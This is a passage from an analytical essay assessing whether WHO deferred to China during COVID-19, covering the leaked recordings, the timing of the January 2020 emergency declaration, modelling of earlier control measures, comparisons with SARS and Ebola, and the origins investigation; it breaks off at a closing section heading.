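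Alvarez (2020) lists overdependence on states first among five disorders that WHO shares with other expert bodies in the United Nations system. He thinks the Trump administration misdiagnosed WHO's problems, but that WHO still failed to meet the threat. In March 2020 the Carnegie Endowment (2020), an American foreign policy institute, asked whether WHO could be any better than the states that have a say over it.

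If WHO's design is to blame, WHO should have been just as reticent with other governments, and it was. Using more of the leaked recordings, the Associated Press (2020), in *Recordings reveal WHO's analysis of pandemic in private*, found the same gap between private and public words about several rich democracies:

- In February, Ryan told colleagues that "something is not right" with Japan's handling of the outbreak on the Diamond Princess cruise ship, and Grein warned them to "tread carefully".
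- Grein said that efforts to get details from European countries had "spectacularly failed". On 8 March, Tedros tweeted praise for Italy's "bold, courageous steps".
- Ryan privately called Britain's strategy "problematic" and expected a great many deaths from it.

When a reporter asked on 11 March which countries were doing too little, Ryan replied, "you know who you are". He said WHO did not criticise its member states in public.

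That is good evidence against a special arrangement with Beijing. It also counts against the simplest version of the argument about money. The United States was WHO's largest donor, at about $450 million a year, so an agency that deferred only to its donors would have had little reason to favour China over the United States.

But the rule Ryan described had exceptions. WHO publicly challenged China over SARS in 2003, and in the same year it called on Nigeria to end its boycott of the polio vaccine. In September 2019 it rebuked Tanzania, a much weaker country than China, for withholding details of a suspected Ebola outbreak. Ryan raised the Tanzanian case himself in January 2020 and told colleagues, "We have to be consistent." Three cases are too few to prove that WHO spares powerful countries, but they show that its constitution did not force it to stay silent, even though states had given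 it few powers.

Ryan and Gostin differed on whether China had met its legal obligations. Ryan told colleagues that China was supplying the minimum the law required, which left WHO little to object to. Gostin told FRONTLINE that China had clearly broken the IHR by failing to report the outbreak, and had not fully answered WHO's questions. Gostin's reading looks stronger on the genome, because the IHR list laboratory results among the details a state should supply where possible.

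### WHO's reply to the United States in 2026

WHO (2026) answered US government accusations on 24 January 2026 that it had obstructed the sharing of critical information and then concealed its failures. The United States had announced two days earlier that its withdrawal was complete. WHO conceded that "no organization or government got everything right" but stood by its pandemic response. On X, Tedros called the American reasons for leaving "untrue", according to an AFP report in Newsmax, *WHO Chief Says Reasons US Gave for Withdrawing 'Untrue'* (2026).

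Most of the reply is about how quickly WHO acted. WHO said it had alerted the world, convened experts and published guidance for governments by 11 January 2020, when China reported the first death. When Tedros declared the emergency on 30 January, fewer than 100 cases and no deaths had been reported outside China. WHO added that it had advised governments but the decisions were theirs, and that it served all countries "without fear or favour".

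The dates are accurate, and they refute the claim that WHO delayed releasing news of the outbreak. But WHO did not defend its praise of China or mention that China had withheld data. It also claimed to have "shared all information it had rapidly and transparently with the world", which the recordings make hard to accept. WHO may well have passed on the case numbers it received, but it did not pass on its own officials' view that those numbers were too limited to plan with. A health ministry deciding whether to screen travellers or stock up on protective equipment would have wanted to know that. Article 11 of the IHR limits what WHO may do with information from a state, but the officials' view of that information did not come from a state.

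### What WHO told the public

The gap between WHO's public and private statements is widest on transmission between people. On 5 January WHO said that, based on China's preliminary information, there was no evidence of significant transmission. A few days later, Ryan told colleagues that this kind of assurance was "not good enough" and that WHO had to see the data for itself. At about the same time, Galea, who in private could get no specifics out of China, praised the "sheer speed" of its response on Chinese state television. He said that new cases appeared to have stopped and that there was no clear evidence of sustained transmission.

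The head of WHO's emergencies programme had already refused in private to rely on the claim that WHO repeated in its tweet of 14 January. The tweet therefore looks less like a case of too much trust in Chinese data, which is how it seemed from WHO's public statements alone. Van Kerkhove told FRONTLINE a year later that her team had asked only how much and where the virus was passing between people, never whether it was. She may have remembered the first days as clearer than they were, but her account fits the tapes.

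The reassurance led at least one reporter to drop a story. After Van Kerkhove's briefing on 14 January, Sui-Lee Wee of The New York Times began writing that WHO had confirmed transmission between people. WHO emailed her that this was a misunderstanding and that there had been no evidence of even limited transmission. She dropped the story, and later said the correction had made her think the outbreak "wasn't such a big deal after all". A WHO spokesman told FRONTLINE that its scientists were not in Wuhan and so could not officially determine whether such transmission was happening. WHO could fairly decline to confirm transmission on those grounds, but they were poor grounds for telling a reporter that there was no evidence of it.

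It is harder to show that governments were as easily reassured. Thai officials assumed from the start that a pneumonia of this kind would spread between people to some extent, and they found the first case outside China by screening passengers from Wuhan. Neither the Associated Press nor FRONTLINE names a government that delayed its preparations because of what WHO said. Countries with few specialists of their own probably did take WHO at its word, since advising them is a large part of its job, but this is a guess.

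### Whether silence would have served as well

WHO could have published the figures, attributed them to China and offered no view on the government's openness. That would have accused nobody, and it would not have encouraged other countries to trust incomplete numbers. Defenders usually leave out this option and compare praise with confrontation, which makes praise look prudent.

Chinese officials sought praise, which is the best reason to think that silence from WHO would have had consequences. During the Joint Mission in February, its Chinese co-lead, Liang Wannian, lobbied the visiting scientists to praise China's response in their report, according to the Associated Press. Bruce Aylward, the adviser to Tedros who led the team, saw this as the "best way to meet China's need for a strong assessment". Colleagues emailed him to suggest that he "dial it back a bit". Officials who wanted praise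 enough to lobby for it would have noticed its absence. But by then praise could do more harm, because it was going into a technical report that other governments would use as evidence.

In early January, China released its most important information after outsiders had made secrecy pointless. State media announced the new virus after an American newspaper had reported it, and the state laboratories published their genomes after Zhang and Holmes had published theirs. WHO had been asking for such information through quiet diplomacy, but the sequence of events shows that goodwill towards WHO did not prompt the genome's release. It does not prove that a public complaint from WHO would have worked, because WHO, unlike a newspaper, needed China's permission to run a health mission there. It also does not show whether WHO's warmest praise helped, because that came at the end of the month, around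 the time of the agreement on the expert team.

Tedros could also have praised Chinese scientists warmly without using the word "transparency". WHO's experts thought the scientists had done "a very good job" of detecting and decoding the virus, and he could have said that. Beijing might have resented the omission, but nothing the Associated Press published from the January tapes shows Chinese officials making the word a condition of their help. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a global health specialist at the University of Sydney, thought that China might have expelled WHO if it had pushed too hard, but also that Tedros had gone too far in defending China and had damaged WHO's credibility.

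## Whether an earlier emergency declaration would have changed the outcome

The American charge that WHO declared the emergency too late holds only if Tedros had grounds to declare it sooner and governments would have acted on an earlier declaration. There is good evidence that he had grounds, but much less that governments would have acted.

### The meetings of 22 and 23 January

The Emergency Committee met by teleconference for four and a half hours on 22 January. Its members disagreed about whether the outbreak was a PHEIC but agreed that it was urgent, according to the statement WHO (2020) published after the meetings. That day they advised against declaring one. Chinese authorities then announced new containment measures in Wuhan, and Tedros called the committee back the next day to consider them. After another three hours the members were still divided.

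On 23 January, Chinese officials gave the committee alarming news. China had 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths, and a quarter of the confirmed patients were severely ill. The virus had passed along chains of at least four patients in Wuhan and at least two in other cities. The committee also had a preliminary estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 other people on average, and an outbreak keeps growing as long as that number stays above 1. Japan, South Korea and Thailand reported on their own cases, and Singapore had a possible one.

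Several committee members thought it too early to declare a PHEIC because of its "restrictive and binary nature". It was binary because the IHR then had no level of alert between no declaration and a PHEIC, and the committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate one. "Restrictive" probably referred to the barriers to travel and trade that tend to follow a declaration, though WHO did not explain the word.

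Despite their disagreement, the members warned other governments that cases might appear in any country. They advised all countries to prepare to find and isolate patients, trace their contacts and prevent onward spread. A week later, when they recommended declaring a PHEIC, they repeated this advice almost word for word. A health ministry that read the first statement therefore had much of the practical advice before the emergency was declared.

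Youngmee Jee, a South Korean infectious disease specialist who sat on the committee, explained in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (2020) that a declaration required a consensus among the members, which they lacked at the first meeting. But she also acknowledged that the IHR leave the decision to the Director-General, so consensus seems to have been a working habit rather than a legal requirement. The habit had a large effect because it meant that no emergency was declared while the committee was divided.

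Jee's list of the 15 members' countries gives little support to the idea that China blocked the declaration from inside the committee. One member came from China, one from the United States and the rest from 11 other countries. A single Chinese member could not have split the committee evenly. However, the members' discussions were confidential, so the published statements cannot rule out that some members worried about Beijing's reaction.

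A shortage of data is a better-documented reason for the committee's hesitation. A small WHO team, including Galea, had just visited Wuhan. According to the Associated Press, local officials told the team about a cluster of infections among more than a dozen doctors and nurses. But the team did not get "transmission trees", which show who infected whom, and could not tell how widely the virus had spread. Galea reported that his Chinese counterparts spoke openly about transmission between people but were still debating whether it was sustained. So China's secrecy may have delayed the emergency declaration by leaving the committee short of evidence, even if no one at WHO deferred to China.

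That excuse has limits. John Mackenzie, who served on a WHO emergency committee during the outbreak, told the Associated Press that the flow of detailed data had slowed drastically once China's central authorities became involved. He also said that transmission between people was "staring at you in the face".

### What changed by 30 January

A week later the members agreed to recommend a PHEIC. The table compares the evidence they had at each meeting, using the earlier statement and WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency* (2020).

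| | 23 January | 30 January |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cases in China | 557 | 7,711 |
| Deaths in China | 17 | 170 |
| Spread outside China | Cases in Japan, South Korea and Thailand; a possible case in Singapore | 83 cases in 18 countries |
| Countries outside China with transmission between people | None mentioned | 3 |
| Committee's advice | Do not declare a PHEIC | Declare a PHEIC |

Confirmed cases in China had risen almost fourteenfold in a week, partly because Chinese health workers were screening and testing far more people. Jee attributed the new consensus to the spread of the virus within other countries. That spread still looked small, since only seven of the 83 patients abroad had not travelled in China. (Tedros gave slightly higher figures in his speech that day.)

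The IHR definition of a PHEIC requires a risk to other states from international spread, but it doesn't require the virus to be already spreading within those states. By 23 January, travellers had carried the virus to several countries. The members who objected that day were applying a stricter test than the definition.

*COVID-19*, the main report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, published in May 2021, supports this reading. The panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January. It admitted that it was writing with hindsight and did not explain how the outbreak met each criterion, but the evidence the committee heard on 23 January is enough to support its conclusion. The panel also had no obvious motive for criticising WHO's timing. Tedros had set it up at the Assembly's request, and its members included Zhong Nanshan,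 the Chinese doctor who had publicly confirmed transmission between people on 20 January.

A late declaration does not show that WHO favoured China, because the committees that advise on PHEICs have applied the criteria inconsistently. Hemmat et al. (2025) analysed 101 of their statements from 2009 to 2023. In 2009 the committee on H1N1 influenza recommended a PHEIC at its first meeting, even though it said it needed more information. During the Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the committee declined to recommend one at three meetings, although it acknowledged that the disease had spread to Uganda. It changed its advice only after a case appeared in Goma, a Congolese city of two million people.

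Congo has far less influence than China, yet the committee met more times about its outbreak before the WHO declared an emergency. That is evidence against special treatment for Beijing. But a loosely applied standard also makes it easier for politics to influence a decision unnoticed, so the inconsistency does not fully clear the committee.

Another explanation for the late alarm is the way WHO reasoned about risk. *Popper's Critical Rationalism as a Response to the Problem of Induction* (Peltonen, 2022) argues that WHO estimated the danger from past observations and revised its view only as surprising facts came in. Because countries had contained two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, a global coronavirus pandemic seemed unlikely. Peltonen says WHO should have started from the worst plausible hypothesis, looked for early signs that it was true, and issued precautionary warnings when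 it found them. This account fits the committee's request for more data, and it would explain a late alarm wherever the virus had appeared.

### What a week of growth was worth

Infections rose quickly enough in January for a week's delay to matter. The Associated Press reported that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January, according to data that China's disease control centre compiled afterwards. At that rate, infections doubled every 3.7 to 4.2 days, so a week's delay meant roughly three to four times as many infections.

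Declaring the emergency a week earlier would have prevented two thirds or more of the cases only if it had led every country to bring forward all its later control measures by a week.

Most of the outbreak's growth in January took place in China, whose government already knew there was an emergency. On 14 January, China's top health official told officials on a confidential teleconference to prepare for a pandemic. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January, so an emergency declaration on 22 January could have brought the lockdown forward by a day at most.

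In other countries, the benefit would have depended on how governments responded. If a declaration a week earlier had led a government to act one day earlier, the country would have had 15% to 17% fewer cases when the measures took effect, assuming cases grew at China's January rate. If the government had acted three and a half days earlier, the reduction would have been 44% to 48%. A government that responded only when its own hospitals began to fill would have gained nothing from an earlier declaration.

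### What the models tested

Researchers have tried to estimate how many cases earlier control measures would have prevented. *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* (Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues, 2020) simulated the epidemic in 340 Chinese cities. The model divided each city's people into those who could catch the virus, those infected but not yet infectious, those who were infectious, and those who had recovered or were in isolation. Each day the model moved some people to the next group and simulated travellers carrying the virus between cities.

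The researchers estimated travel and contact from the locations of people using Baidu, a Chinese internet company, on their smartphones. They then modelled three kinds of control: restricting travel between cities, reducing contact within them, and finding and isolating patients sooner. When they reran the model with all three starting earlier, they found:

- 66% fewer cases by the end of February if the controls had started one week earlier;
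- 86% fewer if they had started two weeks earlier;
- 95% fewer if they had started three weeks earlier.

The middle half of the simulations for a one-week change ranged from 50% to 82%, so the 66% estimate is much less certain than it looks. It agrees with the growth rate, since 66% fewer cases means a week's delay roughly tripled the total. *Transmission dynamics and control measures of COVID-19 outbreak in China* used another model and estimated a somewhat smaller reduction of 57% in confirmed cases and deaths for a one-week change.

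These models simulated earlier control measures in China, not an earlier WHO declaration. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, so starting a week earlier would have meant acting on about 16 January, before the Emergency Committee had met and before China had publicly confirmed transmission between people. The percentages are therefore much better evidence of the effects of China's delay than of WHO's.

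Lai and colleagues also listed weaknesses in their model. It relied on early patients with symptoms in Wuhan, so it may have missed many mild infections. Changes in the weather could have caused some of the decline they credited to controls. Its smartphone data left out many children, and it did not account for masks or handwashing.

The study's comparison of controls helps in judging WHO's advice, because finding and isolating patients early prevented more infections than reducing contact or restricting travel. Most of the people leaving Wuhan for the Chinese New Year holiday had already gone when the city was locked down, so the lockdown could not stop them from taking the virus elsewhere. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University also concluded from the study that travel restrictions came too late to change the total number of cases much. A PHEIC on 22 January would have come too late to catch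 those travellers before they left, but it could have prompted authorities at their destinations to look for them.

Timing mattered outside China as well. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review of transmission models, describes a German study by Dehning and colleagues, who found that changing the timing of social distancing by five days changed the total number of cases at least threefold. Like the other studies, this one measures the effect of a government's decision. None of them estimates how much sooner a government would have made that decision if WHO had declared an emergency earlier.

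### The lost month

Governments' response to the 30 January declaration is the best available evidence of how they would have responded to an earlier one. The Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month", when countries could still have acted to limit the epidemic and prevent the pandemic. Only a minority started comprehensive measures, and many waited until March.

On 30 January, the Emergency Committee told countries that time was short, but that they could still interrupt the spread of the virus if they put "strong measures" in place, including early detection, isolation, contact tracing and social distancing. In early February, Tedros warned of four-to-six-month delays in the supply of masks and protective suits. By March, the estimated gap between the supplies countries needed and what manufacturers could produce was 40%. A government that took these warnings seriously could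 have spent February ordering equipment and expanding its testing.

According to the panel, many governments failed to act because they did not understand how serious the threat was or know how to respond, and because waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the consequences of the new virus remained uncertain. Limited testing made waiting easier to justify. Countries at first tested mainly people with symptoms who had recently come from Wuhan, so they were likely to miss infections caught locally, and their low case numbers were falsely reassuring.

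*Lessons Learnt From the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Stenseth, Dharmarajan and colleagues, 2021) likewise blamed the delayed international response to the PHEIC, saying that the rest of the world "woke up" only in mid-March. George Gao Fu, the head of China's disease control centre, and Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan Institute of Virology co-wrote the paper with others, and both had an interest in diverting attention from what happened in China. The panel's separate review makes the paper's point about February credible, though it does not excuse China's conduct in January.

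Many governments acted only after WHO used the word "pandemic" on 11 March, so they might have responded sooner to a plainer label. According to the panel, many people in February did not seem to understand that a PHEIC was already WHO's highest alert, and demands grew for WHO to call the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal effect, and WHO had used it mainly for influenza, but most people knew it.

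Jee, writing in March, did not expect the new label, "pandemic", to change countries' responses much. The timing does not show whether she was right, because by 11 March the virus was spreading within many countries and some hospitals were filling with desperately ill patients. Governments had several reasons to act at the same time, and the panel did not try to separate the effect of the label from that of the filling hospitals. Even if the label did prompt governments to act, that would support a clearer alarm more than an earlier PHEIC.

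### Governments that did not wait

Some governments acted on much less than an emergency declaration. Taiwan and Hong Kong had started or announced screening of travellers by 1 January, four weeks before the WHO declared a PHEIC. Thailand's screening detected the country's first patient on 8 January, two weeks before the Emergency Committee first met.

The panel examined 28 countries, chosen to include some of the lowest, middling and highest death rates. Countries that recognised the threat early and responded comprehensively did much better than those that waited. The panel named China, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam among the countries that tried to contain the virus aggressively. They traced contacts, isolated suspected cases and coordinated the response centrally. The countries with the worst results delayed action, disregarded scientific evidence and had uncoordinated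 policies.

Early exposure does not explain the difference. Stenseth and colleagues list six places outside mainland China that had more than ten cases around the time of the PHEIC declaration: Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand. Three of these are on the panel's list of countries that pursued aggressive containment. Most of Europe and the Americas had fewer known cases then and more time to prepare.

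But these governments were also better prepared than most. The 2003 SARS epidemic had hit East and Southeast Asia hardest, and governments there had since built clear chains of command for the next outbreak. Taiwan's officials also recognised "atypical pneumonia" as a hint of SARS. Health officials elsewhere might have missed it, and many would have lacked the staff and plans to respond quickly. The early responders show that a well-prepared government did not need a PHEIC, but an unprepared one might still have acted on a better warning.

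Jee wrote that one purpose of a PHEIC is to alert countries with weak public health systems and give WHO a basis for helping them. An earlier declaration was most likely to help these countries. A week's notice would have been more useful to a health ministry with few specialists than to the United States, which had its own disease control agency and officials working inside WHO. Yet the Associated Press reported that the United States was among the countries that took weeks or even months longer than China to respond.

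### Whether WHO's mild tone explains the inaction

WHO's critics can answer that governments did little because WHO had given them a weak warning. The day after the committee first met, Tedros described the spread of the virus in China as "limited", according to the Associated Press. When he declared the emergency, he also praised China and advised against travel restrictions. An official could easily have concluded that China had the outbreak under control and that other countries had little to do.

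The panel partly agreed. It called the alert system "too slow—and too meek" (quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*). But it blamed much of that on the IHR, whose rules it thought emphasized what countries should not do more than what they should. Health Policy Watch concluded that the panel mostly blamed member states for the poor response, not WHO or its leaders.

Governments' response to WHO's travel advice suggests that WHO's tone was not the main problem. Those that had tightened their entry rules by 3 February took the virus seriously enough to defy the advice. Many of them still did not expand testing or prepare their hospitals, though WHO had not discouraged either. Closing a border to foreigners is quick and causes a government few problems at home, while preparing for an epidemic is expensive and disruptive, which fits the panel's view that waiting seemed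 cheaper.

WHO's tone may still have influenced which measures governments thought necessary. A government that believed the virus spread only weakly between people could reasonably expect border checks to be enough. The panel's criticism on this point concerns the weeks before the Emergency Committee met. Until China confirmed transmission between people on 20 January, WHO warned that it was possible and recommended precautions for health workers. The panel thought WHO could have told countries to assume it was already happening, as is prudent with any new respiratory virus until the evidence shows otherwise.

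WHO could have given that advice in its first alert on 5 January, 25 days before it declared the PHEIC. The advice rested on what doctors already knew about similar viruses, so WHO would not have needed any data that China was withholding. It would not have needed a committee's agreement either. Governments that wasted February might well have ignored the advice too. But hospitals could have protected their staff sooner, and laboratories could have prepared to test patients who had never been to Wuhan.

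## Whether WHO could have confronted China

In 2003, WHO openly criticised China over SARS, which is caused by a related virus, and kept working with it. This counts against the argument of WHO's defenders that it had to stay on good terms with China. However, WHO's slowness to raise the alarm over Ebola in 2014, and what China gave it in 2020 and afterwards, complicate the comparison.

### SARS in 2003

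The first known SARS patient fell ill in southern China on 16 November 2002. China notified WHO 87 days later, after about 300 cases and five deaths, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021). *SARS, Governance and the Globalization of Disease* reports that for the next two months the Chinese government repeatedly admitted part of the problem, appeared to cooperate, and then tried to hide the full extent again.

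WHO had weaker rules during the 2003 SARS outbreak than in 2020. Broberg (2020) explains in *A Critical Appraisal of the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations (2005)* that the old IHR covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and that WHO depended on states to report their own outbreaks, which they often failed to do. WHO went well beyond those rules. It issued global alerts on 12 and 15 March, the second with emergency advice for travellers and airlines, and from April it warned against travel to the worst-affected parts of China, Hong Kong and Canada. According to Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen in *WHO decides on the exception*, WHO had no mandate for such warnings, and its public criticism of governments broke with its usual practice.

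Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, was WHO's Director-General during the 2003 SARS outbreak. On 7 April she told reporters in New Delhi that China should have let WHO's experts into Guangdong, the province where the outbreak began, sooner. "It should have happened earlier, in my opinion," she said, according to VOA's *China's Cooperation on SARS is Improving, Says WHO* (2003). She also described the current collaboration as good and declined to judge whether China was doing enough. She later contradicted officials who thought the outbreak was coming under control, according to The Irish Times' *New WHO warning as SARS death toll reaches 214 in China*. Focus Taiwan reported her recollection that she also sent experts to Taiwan despite China's opposition.

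China changed course in April 2003. It let WHO's team into Guangdong on 3 April, and on 18 April it warned officials not to withhold or delay information. Two days later it sacked the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and it eventually admitted to hundreds more cases in the capital, according to Fleck (2003), in *How SARS changed the world in less than six months*. China did not break with WHO. On 18 May the vice premier, Wu Yi, met Brundtland in Geneva and "spoke highly" of WHO's work, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Premier Wu Yi Meets WHO Director-General* (2003).

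It is unclear whether Brundtland's criticism of China worked. WHO's team entered Guangdong four days before she spoke in New Delhi, so her remarks did not open the province. China made later concessions after her remarks, but it was still under other pressures. Other governments had also criticised it severely, and travellers had carried the virus to Hong Kong, Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto, which made the outbreak much harder to hide.

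WHO's travel warnings probably put more pressure on governments than its public statements did. Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen report that the affected governments protested in public while trying to meet WHO's conditions for lifting the warnings. WHO twice refused Taiwan's requests to be removed from the list. When it agreed, Taiwan's director of disease control said that the economy "could not stand much longer" under the warning, according to PBS (2003). A travel warning could harm a country much as a formal sanction would. Tedros gave up that source of pressure in January 2020 when he advised against travel restrictions.

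Even in 2003, WHO limited its challenge to China. *China vs the WHO* (2019), an article in *International Affairs*, argues that WHO acted as if global health came before national sovereignty but never said so. Brundtland fits that description, since she complained about a delay but did not claim a right to enter the country.

### What had changed by 2020

Brundtland depended less on China for information than Tedros did. By mid-March 2003, SARS was spreading in several places where WHO could study it directly. Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Vietnam, had first drawn attention to the disease, and an international network of laboratories identified the virus within a month. At the end of January 2020, almost all the known COVID-19 patients were in China, so losing access there would have deprived WHO of most of what it could hope to learn. This excuse for not confronting China weakened over the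 following weeks as large outbreaks began elsewhere.

China had also acted faster in 2020 than it did with SARS. Li and colleagues count 26 days from the first known case to China's notification of WHO, against 87 for SARS. Their 26-day count favours China because it treats China's reply of 3 January as a notification, and researchers have proposed different dates for the first case. Most of Li's team also work at Chinese institutions. Still, WHO staff reached Wuhan 20 days after WHO's China office found the first public notice, whereas in 2003 they entered Guangdong 51 days after China's notification. In January 2020, Tedros was dealing with a government that had been evasive for weeks, compared with months when Brundtland criticised it.

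Legal scholars disagree about whether governments later endorsed or restricted the bold approach WHO took to SARS in 2003. Benvenisti (2020) argues that governments passed up the chance to endorse it in 2005. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, WHO's conduct set a precedent for the new rules. Both are partly right, because the revised IHR permitted much of what WHO had improvised but added the consultations that now precede an emergency declaration.

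Some of the resistance to WHO came from outside China. Fleck reports that critics accused it of exaggerating SARS and causing economic damage, particularly in Toronto. In May 2003 the Assembly urged states to report cases promptly and openly, but its resolution created no new obligations and did not expand WHO's powers, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). This history may help to explain why the Director-General was cautious in 2020, though it explains the slow warnings better than his warm praise for China, which no rule required.

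China had become more influential too. After SARS it became more active in global health and began treating disease as a foreign policy matter, according to *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy*. China put considerable diplomatic effort into getting Margaret Chan, who had led Hong Kong's response to SARS, elected as WHO's Director-General in 2006. By 2020 it had the world's second-largest economy. An open quarrel would probably have harmed WHO more than in 2003, but that does not show that Tedros kept quiet for this reason.

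### Ebola in 2014

WHO's response to Ebola in West Africa suggests that it does not defer only to powerful states. The epidemic was concentrated in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, three of the world's poorest countries. WHO, under Chan, waited five months after the first confirmed case to declare an emergency, while Guinea's government resisted drawing more international attention to the outbreak. The BMJ's *Global health disruptors* (2018) describes Chan and Brundtland as strong leaders who differed over how much deference WHO owed its member states.

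Broberg writes that the later reviews of the Ebola response were all critical. Some concluded that better preparation and a faster, better coordinated response might have prevented most of the 11,000 deaths. That estimate covers the whole response, so it does not show how many people died because WHO declared the emergency late. Koenig, in *The Art of Collective Response in Global Health Governance*, notes that SARS and Ebola both reached the fifth of six phases on WHO's scale and should have prompted similar efforts at containment. Governments contained SARS, while the Ebola crisis dragged on.

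Besides Guinea's resistance, Chan's experience in 2009 may also help explain the delay in 2014. In 2009 she had quickly declared an emergency over a new influenza that had appeared in Mexico and the United States. It turned out to be fairly mild, and critics accused WHO of causing unnecessary fear, making its decisions in secret and serving the companies that sold vaccines. A Director-General who had been through that might well wait longer the next time, whichever country was involved. Chan's speed in 2009 also makes it harder to attribute the later delay simply to a belief in deferring to states.

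Past experience of Ebola was also misleading. Earlier outbreaks had not spread far because patients quickly became too ill to travel, as Fleck explained in WHO's own journal in 2003. That history could have led WHO's experts to underestimate the danger in 2014, even if they were not worried about offending Guinea.

A third possible motive lies between good-faith error and deference. WHO officials might have delayed an alarm to spare West Africans the travel and trade restrictions that often follow, which poor countries are least able to withstand. Sparing a population hardship is different from obeying its government, although either motive can keep WHO silent. If the evidence already justified an alarm, the delay also left more people exposed to the disease.

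If Guinea's objections did slow WHO down in 2014, a state can obtain deference without having China's power. WHO may avoid conflict with any government whose cooperation it needs to reach patients. But it publicly rebuked Tanzania over suspected Ebola in 2019, so it did not treat all poor states alike. China's power could still have mattered in 2020, since WHO may have had different reasons for holding back in Guinea and in China.

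### What the Joint Mission saw

The WHO-China Joint Mission of February 2020 is the best evidence that courtesy got results. Foreign experts from Germany, Japan, Nigeria, Russia, Singapore, South Korea and the United States worked alongside Chinese experts for nine days. According to WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), the team visited hospitals, community clinics, railway stations and airports, research institutes, local disease control centres, and warehouses of medicines and protective equipment.

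The team saw much more of China's response than of how the outbreak had begun. Only some of its members went to Wuhan, and they went to see how the city was slowing the spread, caring for patients and protecting health workers, not to find the source of the virus. The live-animal and fresh-food market on the team's itinerary was outside Wuhan.

WHO published the mission's report four days after the visit ended. It contained the following:

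- what was known about the virus and the course of the outbreak in different Chinese cities;
- how often patients infected their contacts in different settings;
- how the disease progressed and how severe it was;
- what the Chinese authorities had done in response, and what researchers still needed to find out;
- recommendations for China, for countries with and without cases, and for the public.

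According to Stenseth and colleagues, the report also divided China's control measures into three phases. In the first, the authorities tried to stop cases leaving Wuhan while looking for an animal source. In the second, they concentrated on treating patients and slowing transmission through measures such as contact tracing, quarantine and limits on movement. In the third, they dealt with isolated clusters and tried to balance disease control against economic and social life.

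Quiet diplomacy therefore obtained useful information at a time when most governments had few patients and had yet to prepare. But China had its own reasons to welcome the visit, since by mid-February it could show visitors an impressive response and its officials wanted a favourable report. They might have admitted the team even if Tedros had praised China's transparency less.

WHO did disclose some of the mission's limits. The report included the full agenda, which showed where the team had gone, and listed the animal source and the unexplained early cases among the open questions. But the agenda would not show any visits that China had refused. Whether WHO deferred to China by accepting these terms depends partly on whether it asked for more access.

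### The search for the virus's origin

In May 2020 the Assembly asked WHO to help find the source of the virus. WHO and China agreed on the terms of a joint study in July, but the international team did not travel to Wuhan until January 2021. The team worked there with Chinese colleagues for about a month. Their March 2021 report described the earliest cases and the animal and environmental studies, but did not identify the origin.

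The team rated a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely", although it had not been in a position to investigate one thoroughly. In *The Question of the Origins of COVID-19 and the Ends of Science*, Komesaroff and Dwyer (2023) argue firmly that the virus came from animals, but they note that a forensic investigation of the Wuhan Institute of Virology was outside the team's terms of reference. WHO had agreed on those terms with China, the country under investigation.

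The team's proposals for further work show how much remained undone even on the questions it could examine. It wanted laboratories to test hundreds of thousands of stored blood samples from Wuhan for antibodies. It wanted about 76,000 medical files reviewed again, because the first review had used early definitions of the disease. It also proposed tracing the animals sold at the seafood market back through traders and farms.

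Tedros, who had defended China's openness a year earlier, disputed the study's rating of the laboratory hypothesis and called on China to share raw data. By July 2021 he was also asking for audits of laboratories. Gostin told the South China Morning Post (2021) that no Director-General had condemned a member state so publicly since Brundtland criticised China over SARS. Gostin thought that China had exhausted Tedros's patience, but also that Tedros was under pressure from Western governments and faced an election the following year. If Gostin is right, the governments that choose the Director-General can push for public criticism of a member state as well as for silence.

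WHO then set up an advisory group of 27 experts to continue the work. China's disease control centre and health commission gave presentations to the group, and in 2023 the centre released genetic data from samples taken at the Huanan market. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* asked for the rest of the available data. China stayed in contact with WHO after Tedros's criticism, but it chose what to share.

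By the time the group published its assessment in June 2025, after 52 meetings, three kinds of information were still missing. According to WHO (2025), China had not supplied:

- hundreds of genetic sequences from people infected early in the pandemic;
- more detailed information about the animals sold at Wuhan's markets;
- information about the work done in Wuhan's laboratories and their biosafety conditions.

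WHO had also asked for the health records of laboratory staff. The group said that without such material it could neither rule out a laboratory accident nor establish that one had happened. It found that most of the available published evidence supported an animal source, but it could not say when, where or how the virus first infected people. It found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural mutation, and it promised to reconsider if new evidence appeared. HHS overstated this finding when it charged that WHO had rejected the possibility of manipulation.

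Other governments besides China also held information back. WHO had asked Germany and the United States for material and did not receive everything it needed. Tedros said that neither WHO nor the group had seen other governments' intelligence reports on the origin or the data behind them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

Members of the group from China, Russia and Cambodia asked WHO not to list them as authors, and another expert resigned two weeks before publication. Later, 23 of the original 27 members summarised the findings in *COVID's origins*, an article in Nature. China's health commission rejected part of the assessment, said it contained no new evidence and complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025), a report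 by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

After four years of public appeals, WHO still lacked the records it most wanted. Defenders of quiet diplomacy can cite this as evidence that criticism achieves little. Komesaroff and Dwyer argue that accusations against Chinese scientists also undermined the cooperation an investigation needed. But WHO had not obtained the records by quiet diplomacy either, and its appeals began only after it had agreed to a joint study on terms that left out a forensic investigation.

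### How far the cases settle the matter

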